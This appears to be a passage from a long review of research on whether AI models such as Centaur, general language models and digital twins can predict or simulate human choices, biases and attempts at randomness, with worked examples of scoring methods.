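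Such tests can exaggerate how much a piece of text matters. A model trained only on complete transcripts may perform badly when words are missing, regardless of how useful those words were. On a planning task, masking raised the score, where lower is better, from 0.52 to 0.97. That is far worse than a coin flip, so the model must have been making confident mistakes on input unlike its training data. The same problem affects Xie and Zhu's finding that Centaur underperforms without a history. A fairer test would be to train a new model on the reduced transcripts and measure its performance.

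### 256 digits and one millisecond

Other critics looked beyond ordinary experiments for behaviour that no person could produce. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had tested Centaur severely enough, and that it lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, a news story for *Science*, that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in the team's test of short-term memory, where people commonly manage about seven, and that the team could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond in a test of reaction time.

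The memory result follows from how language models work. The digits stay in Centaur's input while it answers, so it can copy them out, which a person who has heard them once cannot do. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, but its participants presumably never had to recall anywhere near 256 digits. Centaur may therefore have learned the mistakes people make with lists of ordinary length without learning that human memory has a limit.

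A response time of 1 millisecond is impossible for a person, since a nerve signal takes longer than that to get from the eye to the hand. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on response times in a different way. People tend to respond more slowly when they are torn between options, so the team checked whether participants took longer on choices where Centaur's probabilities were more evenly spread. Across nearly four million responses, a statistical model using Centaur's probabilities accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models' probabilities and 75% for Llama's. Centaur's probabilities therefore contain information about how long people hesitate, even though Centaur can produce an impossible time when prompted for one.

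Bowers's two results do not change the scores on ordinary experiments, but they contradict the claim that Centaur can simulate "any experiment", because a request to remember 256 digits is easy to express in natural language. They also mean that a researcher could not use Centaur to find out at what length people's memory fails.

### Can it stand in for participants?

Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could try out an experiment on Centaur before recruiting people, for example to see which design produces the largest effect. According to Namazova and colleagues, a participant simulator must reproduce the known effects in a range of tasks and conditions, and also work in experiments that nobody has run yet. It need not work as the mind does, just as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists without modelling how a protein folds. But the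 simulator must do well in open-loop simulation, which good prediction does not guarantee.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that repeats the last choice most of the time. Suppose one of two slot machines pays off on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and after fifty rounds the odds swap without warning. A sensible player sticks with the good machine, notices the change and moves to the other one. The repetition rule predicts nearly all of this player's choices, missing only the switch, but when the rule is used to play the game, its choices don't depend on the rewards.

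They ran Centaur on this game and compared its choices with those of a simple mathematical learner, which raises or lowers its estimate of each machine after every reward. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the old machine to the end. Llama switched more convincingly. Because the learner is an equation, these results are not direct evidence that Centaur differs from people, although people normally change machines within several rounds of such a swap.

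The two teams reached opposite conclusions about the horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data. Players are told which of two slot machines to play for the first four choices, then get either one or six free choices. With six free choices left, people are more willing to try a machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. In the open-loop simulations of Binz and colleagues, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average against 52.78 for people, and it sought out information to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated choices did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, and that its share of good choices did not rise over the six free choices as people's did.

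These results can both be right. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round. A simulated player can earn about as much as a person while exploring at the wrong moments. For someone designing an experiment on exploration, that failure in timing matters more than the match in rewards.

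Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Players work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck with old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A specialised model was better at both predicting and simulating people.

Simulation seems to work better for experiments close to the training data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), theories drawn from Centaur's simulated choices also held for people. The task was to choose between options with several numerical features, and the training data, Psych-101, included a version in which each feature was either present or absent. According to *Sparks*, the task suited Centaur partly because it gives no feedback and each choice is independent of the last, so small errors can't build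 up. *Sparks* recommends using human participants for experiments further from the training data.

Binz's group does not appear to have published a formal reply to its critics. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for his feedback on how to use and evaluate the model, and he conceded to The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind. His team's central result, that Centaur predicts the next choice of new participants better than existing models do, still stands because none of these critics disputes it. The broader claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment does not hold. It generalises to many variations on familiar experiments, but it can fail on a standard test, as it did with card sorting.

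### From one task to another

Psych-101 does not link a person's behaviour in one experiment to their behaviour in another. Centaur can learn during a session that someone avoids risk, but it could not learn from its training data whether people who avoid risk with slot machines also offer more to strangers. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) collected data that link each person's behaviour across tasks. Its 601 participants, all living in the United States, each did six of twelve tasks. The tasks fall into four groups: slot machines, trade-offs involving risk or delay, learning and judging categories, and social decisions such as sharing money.

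They began with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model than Llama 3.1 70B, and fine-tuned it on Psych-101 to make their own version of Centaur. They then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from a transcript of the same person doing another. This model, Cross-Centaur, predicted new participants better than their version of Centaur in every group of tasks. Part of this gain must come from training on the same twelve tasks, so the gain alone does not show that the model had learned anything about individuals.

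To check this, Asano and colleagues swapped in another participant's transcript. If Cross-Centaur was using information about the individual, the swap should make its predictions worse. Lower scores are better in this table too.

| Choices to predict | Related task, same person | Related task, someone else | Unrelated task, same person | Unrelated task, someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
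| Risk and delay | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Categories and judgements | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Social decisions | 1.094 | 1.130 | 1.120 | 1.125 |

Giving Cross-Centaur the right person's transcript usually helped when the two tasks came from the same group, most of all for risk and delay. How a person chooses between lotteries evidently helps predict how long they will keep drawing cards when one of them could wipe out their winnings. When the tasks came from different groups, using the right person's transcript instead of someone else's made almost no difference. For slot machines, the model did slightly better with no transcript (0.745).

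Asano and colleagues conclude that behaviour in one domain helps to predict behaviour in another, but these figures support that only weakly. Their scoring method may hide some of the benefit, because Cross-Centaur also sees a person's earlier choices in the new task, so the old transcript is most useful for the first few choices and adds little after that. Another of their tests also supports their conclusion. They trained a small classifier to predict from Cross-Centaur's internal activity whether a person would score above or below the median in a task. For risk and delay, it was right 75% of the time when the transcript came from a related task and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when it came from an unrelated one.

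Cross-Centaur also underestimates how much people differ. In a game with one safe and one risky option, Asano and colleagues measured how many points each person lost by not making the best choice, then compared this with the loss Cross-Centaur predicted. The two were strongly correlated, at 0.84, so the predictions largely separated the better players from the worse ones. But the predicted losses covered a narrower range than the real ones, and were too close to the average for the most extreme players.

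## Do general language models reproduce human irrationality?

Centaur learned from records of people's choices. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, and their developers then train them to give helpful answers. That text includes many textbook accounts of anchoring and loss aversion, but few records of which of two gambles a particular person chose.

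A model could reproduce irrationality by making human errors itself, for example if an irrelevant number shifted its estimates. It could also predict people's errors without making them, just as a psychologist can predict that an irrelevant number may sway shoppers. A model used to simulate a participant has to behave as though it made the errors, but one used to forecast behavior only has to predict them.

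### Choosing, predicting and inferring

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models available in early 2024 on 9,831 gambles from the choices13k dataset. The models predicted what a participant would choose and, in a separate test, made the choice themselves. The second test left out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost. Some prompts asked for an immediate answer, while others asked the model to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

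When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90, so it did not reproduce people's errors in either its choices or its predictions.

These figures overstate the gap somewhat. The human figure uses the share of participants who chose each gamble, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. A model that reasoned before answering gave practically the same answer every time, so its predictions were all-or-nothing. Because one option either has the higher expected value or doesn't, all-or-nothing predictions can more easily reach a high correlation with it. However, the models still stayed close to expected value when the prompt asked what share of people would choose each option, though slightly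 less so.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, their choices were noisier and further from expected value than people's. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighted probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance of $100 as if it were as good as a 99% chance. This is irrational, but people don't usually behave this way. Prospect theory describes them as distorting probabilities but still taking them into account.

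In a third test, the models judged what other people like. Suppose one person chooses a candy, X, over one other candy, and a second person chooses X over two other candies. The second person gave up more, so she probably likes X more. Psychologists model this inference by running the softmax rule backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(u | choice) ∝ P(choice | u) × P(u),

where u is how much the person values X. Say that X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to her, and every other candy is worth 1. With η = 1, she would choose X over one candy 88% of the time if it were worth 3 and 50% of the time if it were worth 1. Seeing that choice therefore raises the probability that X is worth 3 from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. Seeing her choose X over two candies raises it to 73%.

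In an earlier experiment, people ranked 47 choices of this kind by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. Their rankings correlated 0.98 with the rational model, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with theirs. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, people's rankings matched the rational model less closely, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model (0.74). GPT-4o therefore resembled people much more closely when judging others than when choosing between gambles.

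### How text could teach too much rationality

Liu and colleagues suggest that editing is part of the cause. Editing removes mistakes and bad arguments from books, news articles and blog posts, so training data drawn from them contains fewer errors than people make. Another possible cause is the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters may reward the behaviour they expect from others, and people expect others to be more rational than they really are.

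This expectation could also mislead anyone who judges a simulation by how plausible it looks. A reader who assumes that people choose sensibly will find it believable when a simulated participant always takes the better gamble. Comparing the simulation with real choices avoids this problem.

The explanation from training text is plausible but incomplete. The same models were much less rational when they answered immediately, so some of the effect must come from doing the arithmetic before answering. GPT-4o's predictions also became less rational, and closer to people's actual choices, when the prompt asked what monkeys would choose, so it could evidently make less rational predictions but did not make them for humans. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, which would have shown whether the models share a human misconception or have one of their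 own. They do cite an earlier finding that people underestimate how much risk influences others.

### Does greater capability help?

These models are old for the field, and a more capable one might know more about people. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that can measure whether it does. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including gambles, moral dilemmas, personality tests and opinion surveys from more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and predicts what share of the group gave each answer.

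The score depends on the total variation distance between the predicted shares and the real ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / distance of a uniform guess).

Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing. A uniform guess of 50–50 is 0.30 away from the truth. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is 0.18 away, and scores 100 × (1 − 0.18/0.30) = 40. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does worse than the uniform guess scores below zero. In practice the benchmark divides by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people are evenly split.

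The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so on average it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and people's real answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Within a model family, larger models did better, but each doubling in size added only about the same number of points as the last. The models predicted opinions better than they predicted choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and which jokes people find funny.

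Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.46 when it reasoned before answering, while o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer. Hu and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning is too rational for questions that people answer by rules of thumb, which fits the gamble results.

General knowledge seems to matter more than mathematical skill. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, but only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. With so few models, both figures are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.69 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.34 to 0.89 for the second, so the difference between them could be chance. Newer models also tend to improve on many tests at once, so improvements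 other than knowledge could explain the first correlation.

Training a model to follow instructions raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree but lowered them where people are divided. On questions with two options, it helped when the majority was larger than about 76% and hurt when it was smaller. This training teaches a model to give one good answer, which is unhelpful when the task is to estimate a 55% to 45% split in opinion. Centaur, which was trained on data from experiments instead, kept more of the spread in people's answers but scored 8.54 overall, compared with 16.56 for the instruction-following version of Llama.

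### Human preferences and rational beliefs

A single score may hide opposite trends. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on six classic questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. Each model answered each question 100 times, and the researchers classed every answer as rational, human-like or neither.

One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. You receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the sure $500. In a second version, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people now gamble, although both versions leave you with the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A model that made the same pair of choices counted as human-like.

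More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. On the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave one human-like answer, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku gave three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Results were similar on two tasks closer to real life. Larger models forecast a fluctuating series more accurately than smaller ones, but their investments depended more on how striking a stock's price chart looked, as people's do.

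The difference may be that most questions about beliefs have a correct answer, which a better model is more likely to find, whereas mathematics doesn't determine how much someone should dislike a loss. Bini and colleagues offer a similar conjecture for beliefs, but suggest that models pick up their preferences from human raters. Results in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cast doubt on the suggestion about raters. On a benchmark built on Psych-201, the training that follows initial learning from text, which is the stage that uses human ratings, made models from several families less like people.

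Familiarity with the questions could also explain why Claude 3 Opus answered like people on four of six famous preference questions but stayed close to expected value when predicting choices between thousands of obscure gambles. Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks along with the answers most people gave, while most of the gambles in choices13k don't.

Language models have also differed from people in tasks that involve learning from feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and early 2025 with 360 people, mostly students, on three standard tasks. One was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and have to discover which two pay well at first but lose money in the long run. All five models beat the human players. When learning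 models were fitted to the choices, the AI models appeared to rely more on accumulated past outcomes than people did and to choose the best-looking deck more consistently. People drew about equally from the two good decks, which have the same expected payoff, while each AI model favoured one of them.

The models also made different mistakes from people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which Centaur had done badly, people's errors were mostly random slips. Four of the five AI models made fewer errors than people did, but more of their errors came from sticking with an old rule.

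In the third task, players guess which of two colours of box hides a coin and bet part of their points on the guess. People bet little when six of the ten boxes were one colour and much more when nine were. Two models bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. When six boxes are one colour, betting 95% on the more common colour each round multiplies a player's points by 1.19 on average, compared with 1.05 for betting 25%, so the models were close to maximising expected value. But one loss at 95% leaves a player with only 5% of their points. People's cautious bets are irrational by the standard of expected value, but they make sense for someone who wants a good chance of finishing with a decent score.

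### Are newer models more human?

The top SimBench score is the best among models from 2025 and earlier, and later tests of newer models don't show steady improvement. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested digital twins, which are language models given one person's earlier answers and asked to respond as that person. They checked whether the twins, as a group, showed 16 bias effects found in the people themselves. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16, compared with seven for two earlier DeepSeek models. Gemma 4, another recent model, reproduced only five.

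Many of the failures occurred because the models knew too much or reasoned too well. When asked to estimate the number of African countries after seeing an anchor, Gemma 4's twins gave the correct answer, 54, in 99% of cases. The anchor could hardly influence an answer that the model already knew. In another task, all the models' twins used the best strategy, which was to predict the more common outcome every time, but only 30% of people did. In a scenario where a vaccine carried some risk of its own, about 45% of people refused it, compared with 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins across five models.

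Newer models haven't become steadily better at predicting people's errors either. In Pilli and Nallur (2026), *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, 1,648 people made decisions while talking to a chatbot. Both the wording of the options and presenting one as the existing arrangement affected their choices. Some of these biases were stronger in participants who first had a demanding conversation in which they compared musicians' fees and ratings from memory. Language models then predicted each person's decision from the conversation and a few demographic facts. Models in the GPT-4 family did better than GPT-5 at both predicting individual decisions and matching the pattern of biases.

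General capability alone is therefore unlikely to produce human-like errors. To simulate people well, a capable model would have to set aside what it knows where people would make mistakes, and few developers have had a reason to train models to do that.

### From groups to individuals

Predicting a group's answers becomes harder as the description of the group gets more specific. On SimBench questions chosen because groups answered them differently, models' scores fell by an average of 1.2 points when they had to predict the answers of people of a certain gender, and by 9.9 points for people with a certain level of religious practice. A digital twin narrows the description to one person but provides much more information about that person.

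Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of whether a language model can simulate specific people. They created a "digital twin" of each of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. The researchers registered the studies and outcomes in advance.

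They scored accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation across people between the human answers and the twins' answers, which shows whether people who score high have twins who score high.

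| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than one given only demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it was still low. The model given no information had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers changed with the version. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The highest correlation in any set-up was 0.232.

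Some of the weakness comes from the personal data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning method on the same personal information plus other participants' answers to the new question. The method needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, so the twins were still useful. But even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and preferences apparently contain only limited information about how they will respond to something new.

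Twins do better when the new questions resemble the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best average correlation was 0.590. The survey covers work, family and household equipment, so many of the withheld questions were probably similar to ones whose answers the model had received. Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation but not the accuracy.

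### How a low error can hide everyone's differences

Predictions can have high accuracy but low correlation because most people are fairly close to average. Suppose five people rate their dislike of taking risks from 1 to 7, and two sets of twins are used to predict those ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eva | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | | |
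| Twins that all give the average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.867 |
| Twins that are all one point too high | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.833 |

The first set is more accurate, but its answers are all the same, so they don't distinguish Ana from Eva and their correlation with the real ones is undefined. The second set has a larger error but a perfect correlation of 1. A bank that wanted to know the average attitude to risk should use the first set, because its average is exactly right. One looking for the customer most open to a risky investment should use the second, which correctly identifies Ana.

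Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found this problem in real data. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, which runs from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. GPT-4 therefore seemed to have learned something about these people from their posts.

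However, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that gives nearly everyone a high score will usually be close. Two much smaller models had an average error of 0.47 on the same trait without reading any posts. GPT-4's error without the posts was 0.58, so reading them helped a little, but its low average error was almost no evidence that it could recognise an unusual person. GPT-4 did better on agreeableness, where the posts reduced its error for low scorers as well in one version of the test.

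The answers of Peng and colleagues' twins also clustered towards the middle, varying less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. They were closer still to the answers of a model given only demographic facts, a sign of stereotyping.

Twins were also most accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a simulated survey could misrepresent poorer people even if its overall accuracy looked acceptable. Other errors were systematic. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more comfortable with algorithms making hiring decisions.

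The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins knew facts that their human counterparts didn't and did better on quantitative judgement questions. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. People tend to keep the default option, and twins showed this bias strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one, which supports the suspicion about famous questions.

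### Checking a simulated study

Anyone who wants to replace participants with a language model first needs to test it against real answers it hasn't seen, from the same kind of people and to some of the same questions. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for those answers. When Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments, the real effect on people fell within the 95% confidence interval of their predictions in all five, but the effect on the language-model twins fell outside it in three.

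The right comparison depends on what the study is for. Researchers studying averages should compare averages and estimate how many real participants would give equally accurate results. The twins' averages were off by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people. For many purposes, surveying a few dozen people would be cheap and more reliable. Researchers studying how people differ from one another need the correlation across people for each question, the spread of the answers, and separate error figures for people at each end of the scale. A correlation across questions for each person isn't enough, because a twin could score well on it by giving the average answer to each question.

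Each result also needs a baseline. For example, one model's accuracy was 0.748 with personal information and 0.734 without it, so the personal information added little. The group average is another useful baseline because it is often hard to beat. Some researchers also allow for choice noise by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers two weeks later and the twin matches 68%, the adjusted accuracy is 85%. This adjustment is fair, but it raises every method's score, so it should be applied to the baselines too.

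Experiments need further checks because changing one detail in a prompt can change others that the researcher meant to hold constant. Zhang and Ma give the example of telling a model that a respondent is 65, which may also lead it to assume that she is retired, less healthy and on a lower income. An apparent effect of age could then come from any of these. Newly invented tasks help to show whether the model is repeating published findings. Researchers should also check that measures relate to each other as they do in people, for instance that twins who dislike risk also make the choices that risk-averse people make elsewhere.

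Answers from a partial sample of real people can correct some errors. Zhang and Ma used human answers to adjust the twins' responses to a personality questionnaire, which removed most of the difference between the average scores of twins and people. The adjustment did little to improve the match between individual people and their twins on each question, because shifting every twin's answer to a question by the same amount doesn't change which twins score higher than others.

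## Can a machine predict people who are trying to be random?

Unlike people answering a survey, people trying to be random have a reason to hide what they will do next, since any pattern in their choices is a failure at the task. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two researchers at Bell Labs, each built a machine to find such patterns. Both machines played matching pennies, a game in which one player chooses heads or tails and the other wins by guessing the choice. Shannon's machine kept track of whether the person had won or lost the last two rounds and whether they had switched between them. If the person had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that reaction again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Both machines tended to beat people over a long game.

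### Counting what came next

Later programs do much the same by counting. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, describe one that served as the opponent in an online game. Suppose a player has entered these twelve flips:

H T H H T H T T H T H T

The program takes the last flip, the last two and the last three, finds where each pattern occurred before, and counts what came next.

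| Most recent flips | Earlier occurrences | Followed by heads | Followed by tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| H T | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| T H T | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The highest proportion in the table is four out of five, for heads after a single tail, so the program predicts heads. It then adds the player's actual choice to its counts and predicts the next one.

Longer patterns can reveal subtler habits, but each one occurs less often. The program uses patterns no longer than three flips, to mirror a human opponent's limited short-term memory. There are 128 possible patterns of seven flips, so one player would have to enter thousands of flips before the counts for each pattern were reliable. A researcher can collect enough flips by pooling them from many people, but this mixes their habits together.

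### How predictable are human coin flips?

Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, pooled flips in this way. They asked online workers to mimic a fair coin by writing strings of eight heads and tails, usually 50 strings each. Participants had 30 seconds per string, which discouraged them from flipping a real coin. The researchers told them they would be paid only if an algorithm could not confidently identify their flips as human-made. To exclude people who ignored the task, the researchers removed 167 who had repeated any string in more than five rounds, which left 21,975 strings from 471 people.

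The main task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. A lookup table recorded how often people had continued each of the 128 possible openings with heads, and used that share as its forecast. The researchers scored forecasts by squared error. If the forecast is a 60% chance of heads, the error is 0.4² = 0.16 when heads comes up and 0.6² = 0.36 when tails does. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the average error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecast of 50% always has an error of 0.25, which is the lowest possible average for a fair coin.

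The lookup table's error on new strings was 0.2439, slightly better than chance. People were slightly harder to predict than someone who switches between heads and tails exactly 60% of the time, for whom the best possible error is 0.24. With an error of 0.2439, someone who always bet on the more likely outcome would be right at most about 58% of the time.

Existing theories captured only a small part of even this slight predictability. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed that people think of random events as draws from an urn without replacement, so that each head makes another head less likely. In a later theory by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, every past flip pushes the next one the other way:

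P(heads) = 0.5 − α(s₁ + δs₂ + δ²s₃ + …).

s₁ is the most recent flip, s₂ the one before it and so on, with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1. α is the strength of the push, and δ sets how quickly it fades. The urn theory had an error of 0.2494 and a completeness of 10%, meaning that it captured 10% of the predictable variation. The later theory had an error of 0.2492 and a completeness of 13%. Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed the same strings and got completeness figures of 10% and 14%. The introduction to their paper gives 24% for the best theory, but that does not match the errors they report.

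The two theories did badly partly because they predict that people react most strongly to long runs. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, for example, the formula gives a 41% chance of heads after three heads and a 54% chance after T H T. In the data, people chose heads 48% of the time after three heads and 60% of the time after T H T. They hardly reacted to the run, but they often continued an alternating pattern. In an older experiment, people reacted strongly to runs, choosing heads only 30% of the time after three heads, so the theories may suit some groups better than others.

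Simply expecting people to alternate is not enough either. Participants switched on 52.7% of flips, and forecasting a switch with that probability every time would give an error of about 0.2493, roughly the same as the theories. The rest of the predictability depends on combinations of features. When Kleinberg and colleagues gave a standard machine-learning method the number of heads, the rate of switching and the lengths of runs, it captured 93% of the predictable variation. Psychologists had already identified these features, so the theories' main weakness seems to have been how they combined them. In the reanalysis, the number of heads so far captured 59% of the predictable variation by itself, which suggests that people try to balance heads and tails across the whole string.

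These habits also appeared in another group and with labels other than "heads" and "tails". Without retraining, the lookup table had an error of 0.2434 on flips of an imaginary coin marked "r" and "2". On strings that 28 American students had written for an earlier study, its error was 0.2325, so it predicted the students better than it predicted the people it had learned from.

Removing the repetitive participants made people look harder to predict. When Fudenberg and colleagues kept everyone but used only each person's first 25 strings, the lookup table's error fell to 0.2326. The stricter selection makes sense for studying how well people can imitate coin flips when they try, but a company predicting its users' behavior would also have to include those who don't try, and they are easier to predict.

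When the table was built from only a random tenth of the strings, its error was 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50%, because it treated chance patterns in small samples as habits. A more sophisticated AI system could learn from fewer strings, but to do much better than the full table, it would need information beyond the same seven flips, such as who wrote the string or how quickly they typed it.

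Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether a predictor could tell a human string from one produced by a fair coin. A coin produces each of the 256 possible strings equally often. If people write a certain string twice as often as a coin would, and half of all the strings come from people, the chance that a person wrote it is two thirds. The better theory was 15% complete on this task. The lookup table's error was 0.2422, so one string is weak evidence of whether a person or a coin produced it. Fifty strings from the same source are much stronger evidence, because small departures from chance add up.

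### What an opponent changes

In matching pennies, players get feedback after every round, whereas participants writing strings did not find out how random each one looked. Opponents can also exploit a player's patterns. Someone who chooses heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of rounds to an opponent who notices and always guesses heads. A player can prevent every opponent from doing this only by giving each side a 50% chance in every round, regardless of what happened before. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

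The online game that Abellán and colleagues describe used this idea to collect unpredictable choices for physics experiments. In the BIG Bell Test, held mainly on 30 November 2016, about 100,000 people entered 97,347,490 zeros and ones, which set the measurements in 13 experiments, most of them on entangled particles. Players competed against a prediction program and scored better when it failed to predict them. The program did not filter their entries, so the experiments received predictable choices too.

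Even so, 52.4% of the choices were zeros, and neighbouring choices differed 64% of the time. Always betting on a switch would therefore have succeeded more often than the best possible predictor of Kleinberg's strings. But the game rewarded fast typing, while Kleinberg's participants had nearly four seconds per flip. No comparison group played without the feedback, so we can't tell whether it helped. The patterns did not invalidate the physics experiments, because the choices needed to be independent of the particles' hidden properties, and patterned choices can be.

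People seem to choose more randomly when they play against a human opponent. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, cite an experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people played a two-choice game against each other. Their choices were noticeably closer to random than those of people asked to produce a random sequence. Nobody had told the players to be random, but each had a reason to avoid being predictable.

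Feedback can also create new patterns. People often repeat a choice that has just won (win-stay) and change one that has just lost (lose-shift). An opponent who knows this can use the result of the last round to predict the next choice, as Shannon's machine did. Sundvall and Dyson looked for these habits in two rock-paper-scissors experiments with 40 people each. They told participants to win as many rounds as possible. In some blocks, the computer played the three options equally often in random order, so no strategy could reliably beat it.

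In those blocks, participants as a group came close to random play. They chose rock slightly too often, at about 35%, but their next move did not depend significantly on whether they had won, lost or drawn. Individuals were less random than the group as a whole. In each block, 29 to 33 of the 40 participants (73% to 83%) showed a significant bias after at least one outcome. Testing each person nine times would flag some perfectly random players by chance, but on average no more than 45% of them. Some people tended to stay after a win while others tended to shift, and these habits partly cancelled out in the group figures. A lookup table pooled across players would miss them, but a program that kept separate counts for each player might detect them.

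Such habits are not irrational against a computer that plays at random, because every strategy has the same expected result. They put a player at a disadvantage only when the opponent looks for them. In Dyson (2021), *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents*, some participants faced a computer designed to exploit them. They still won about a third of rounds and lost about a third, as they would have by playing at random. The computer's failure is weak evidence about stronger predictors, but it shows that looking for patterns is not enough for a machine to beat people.

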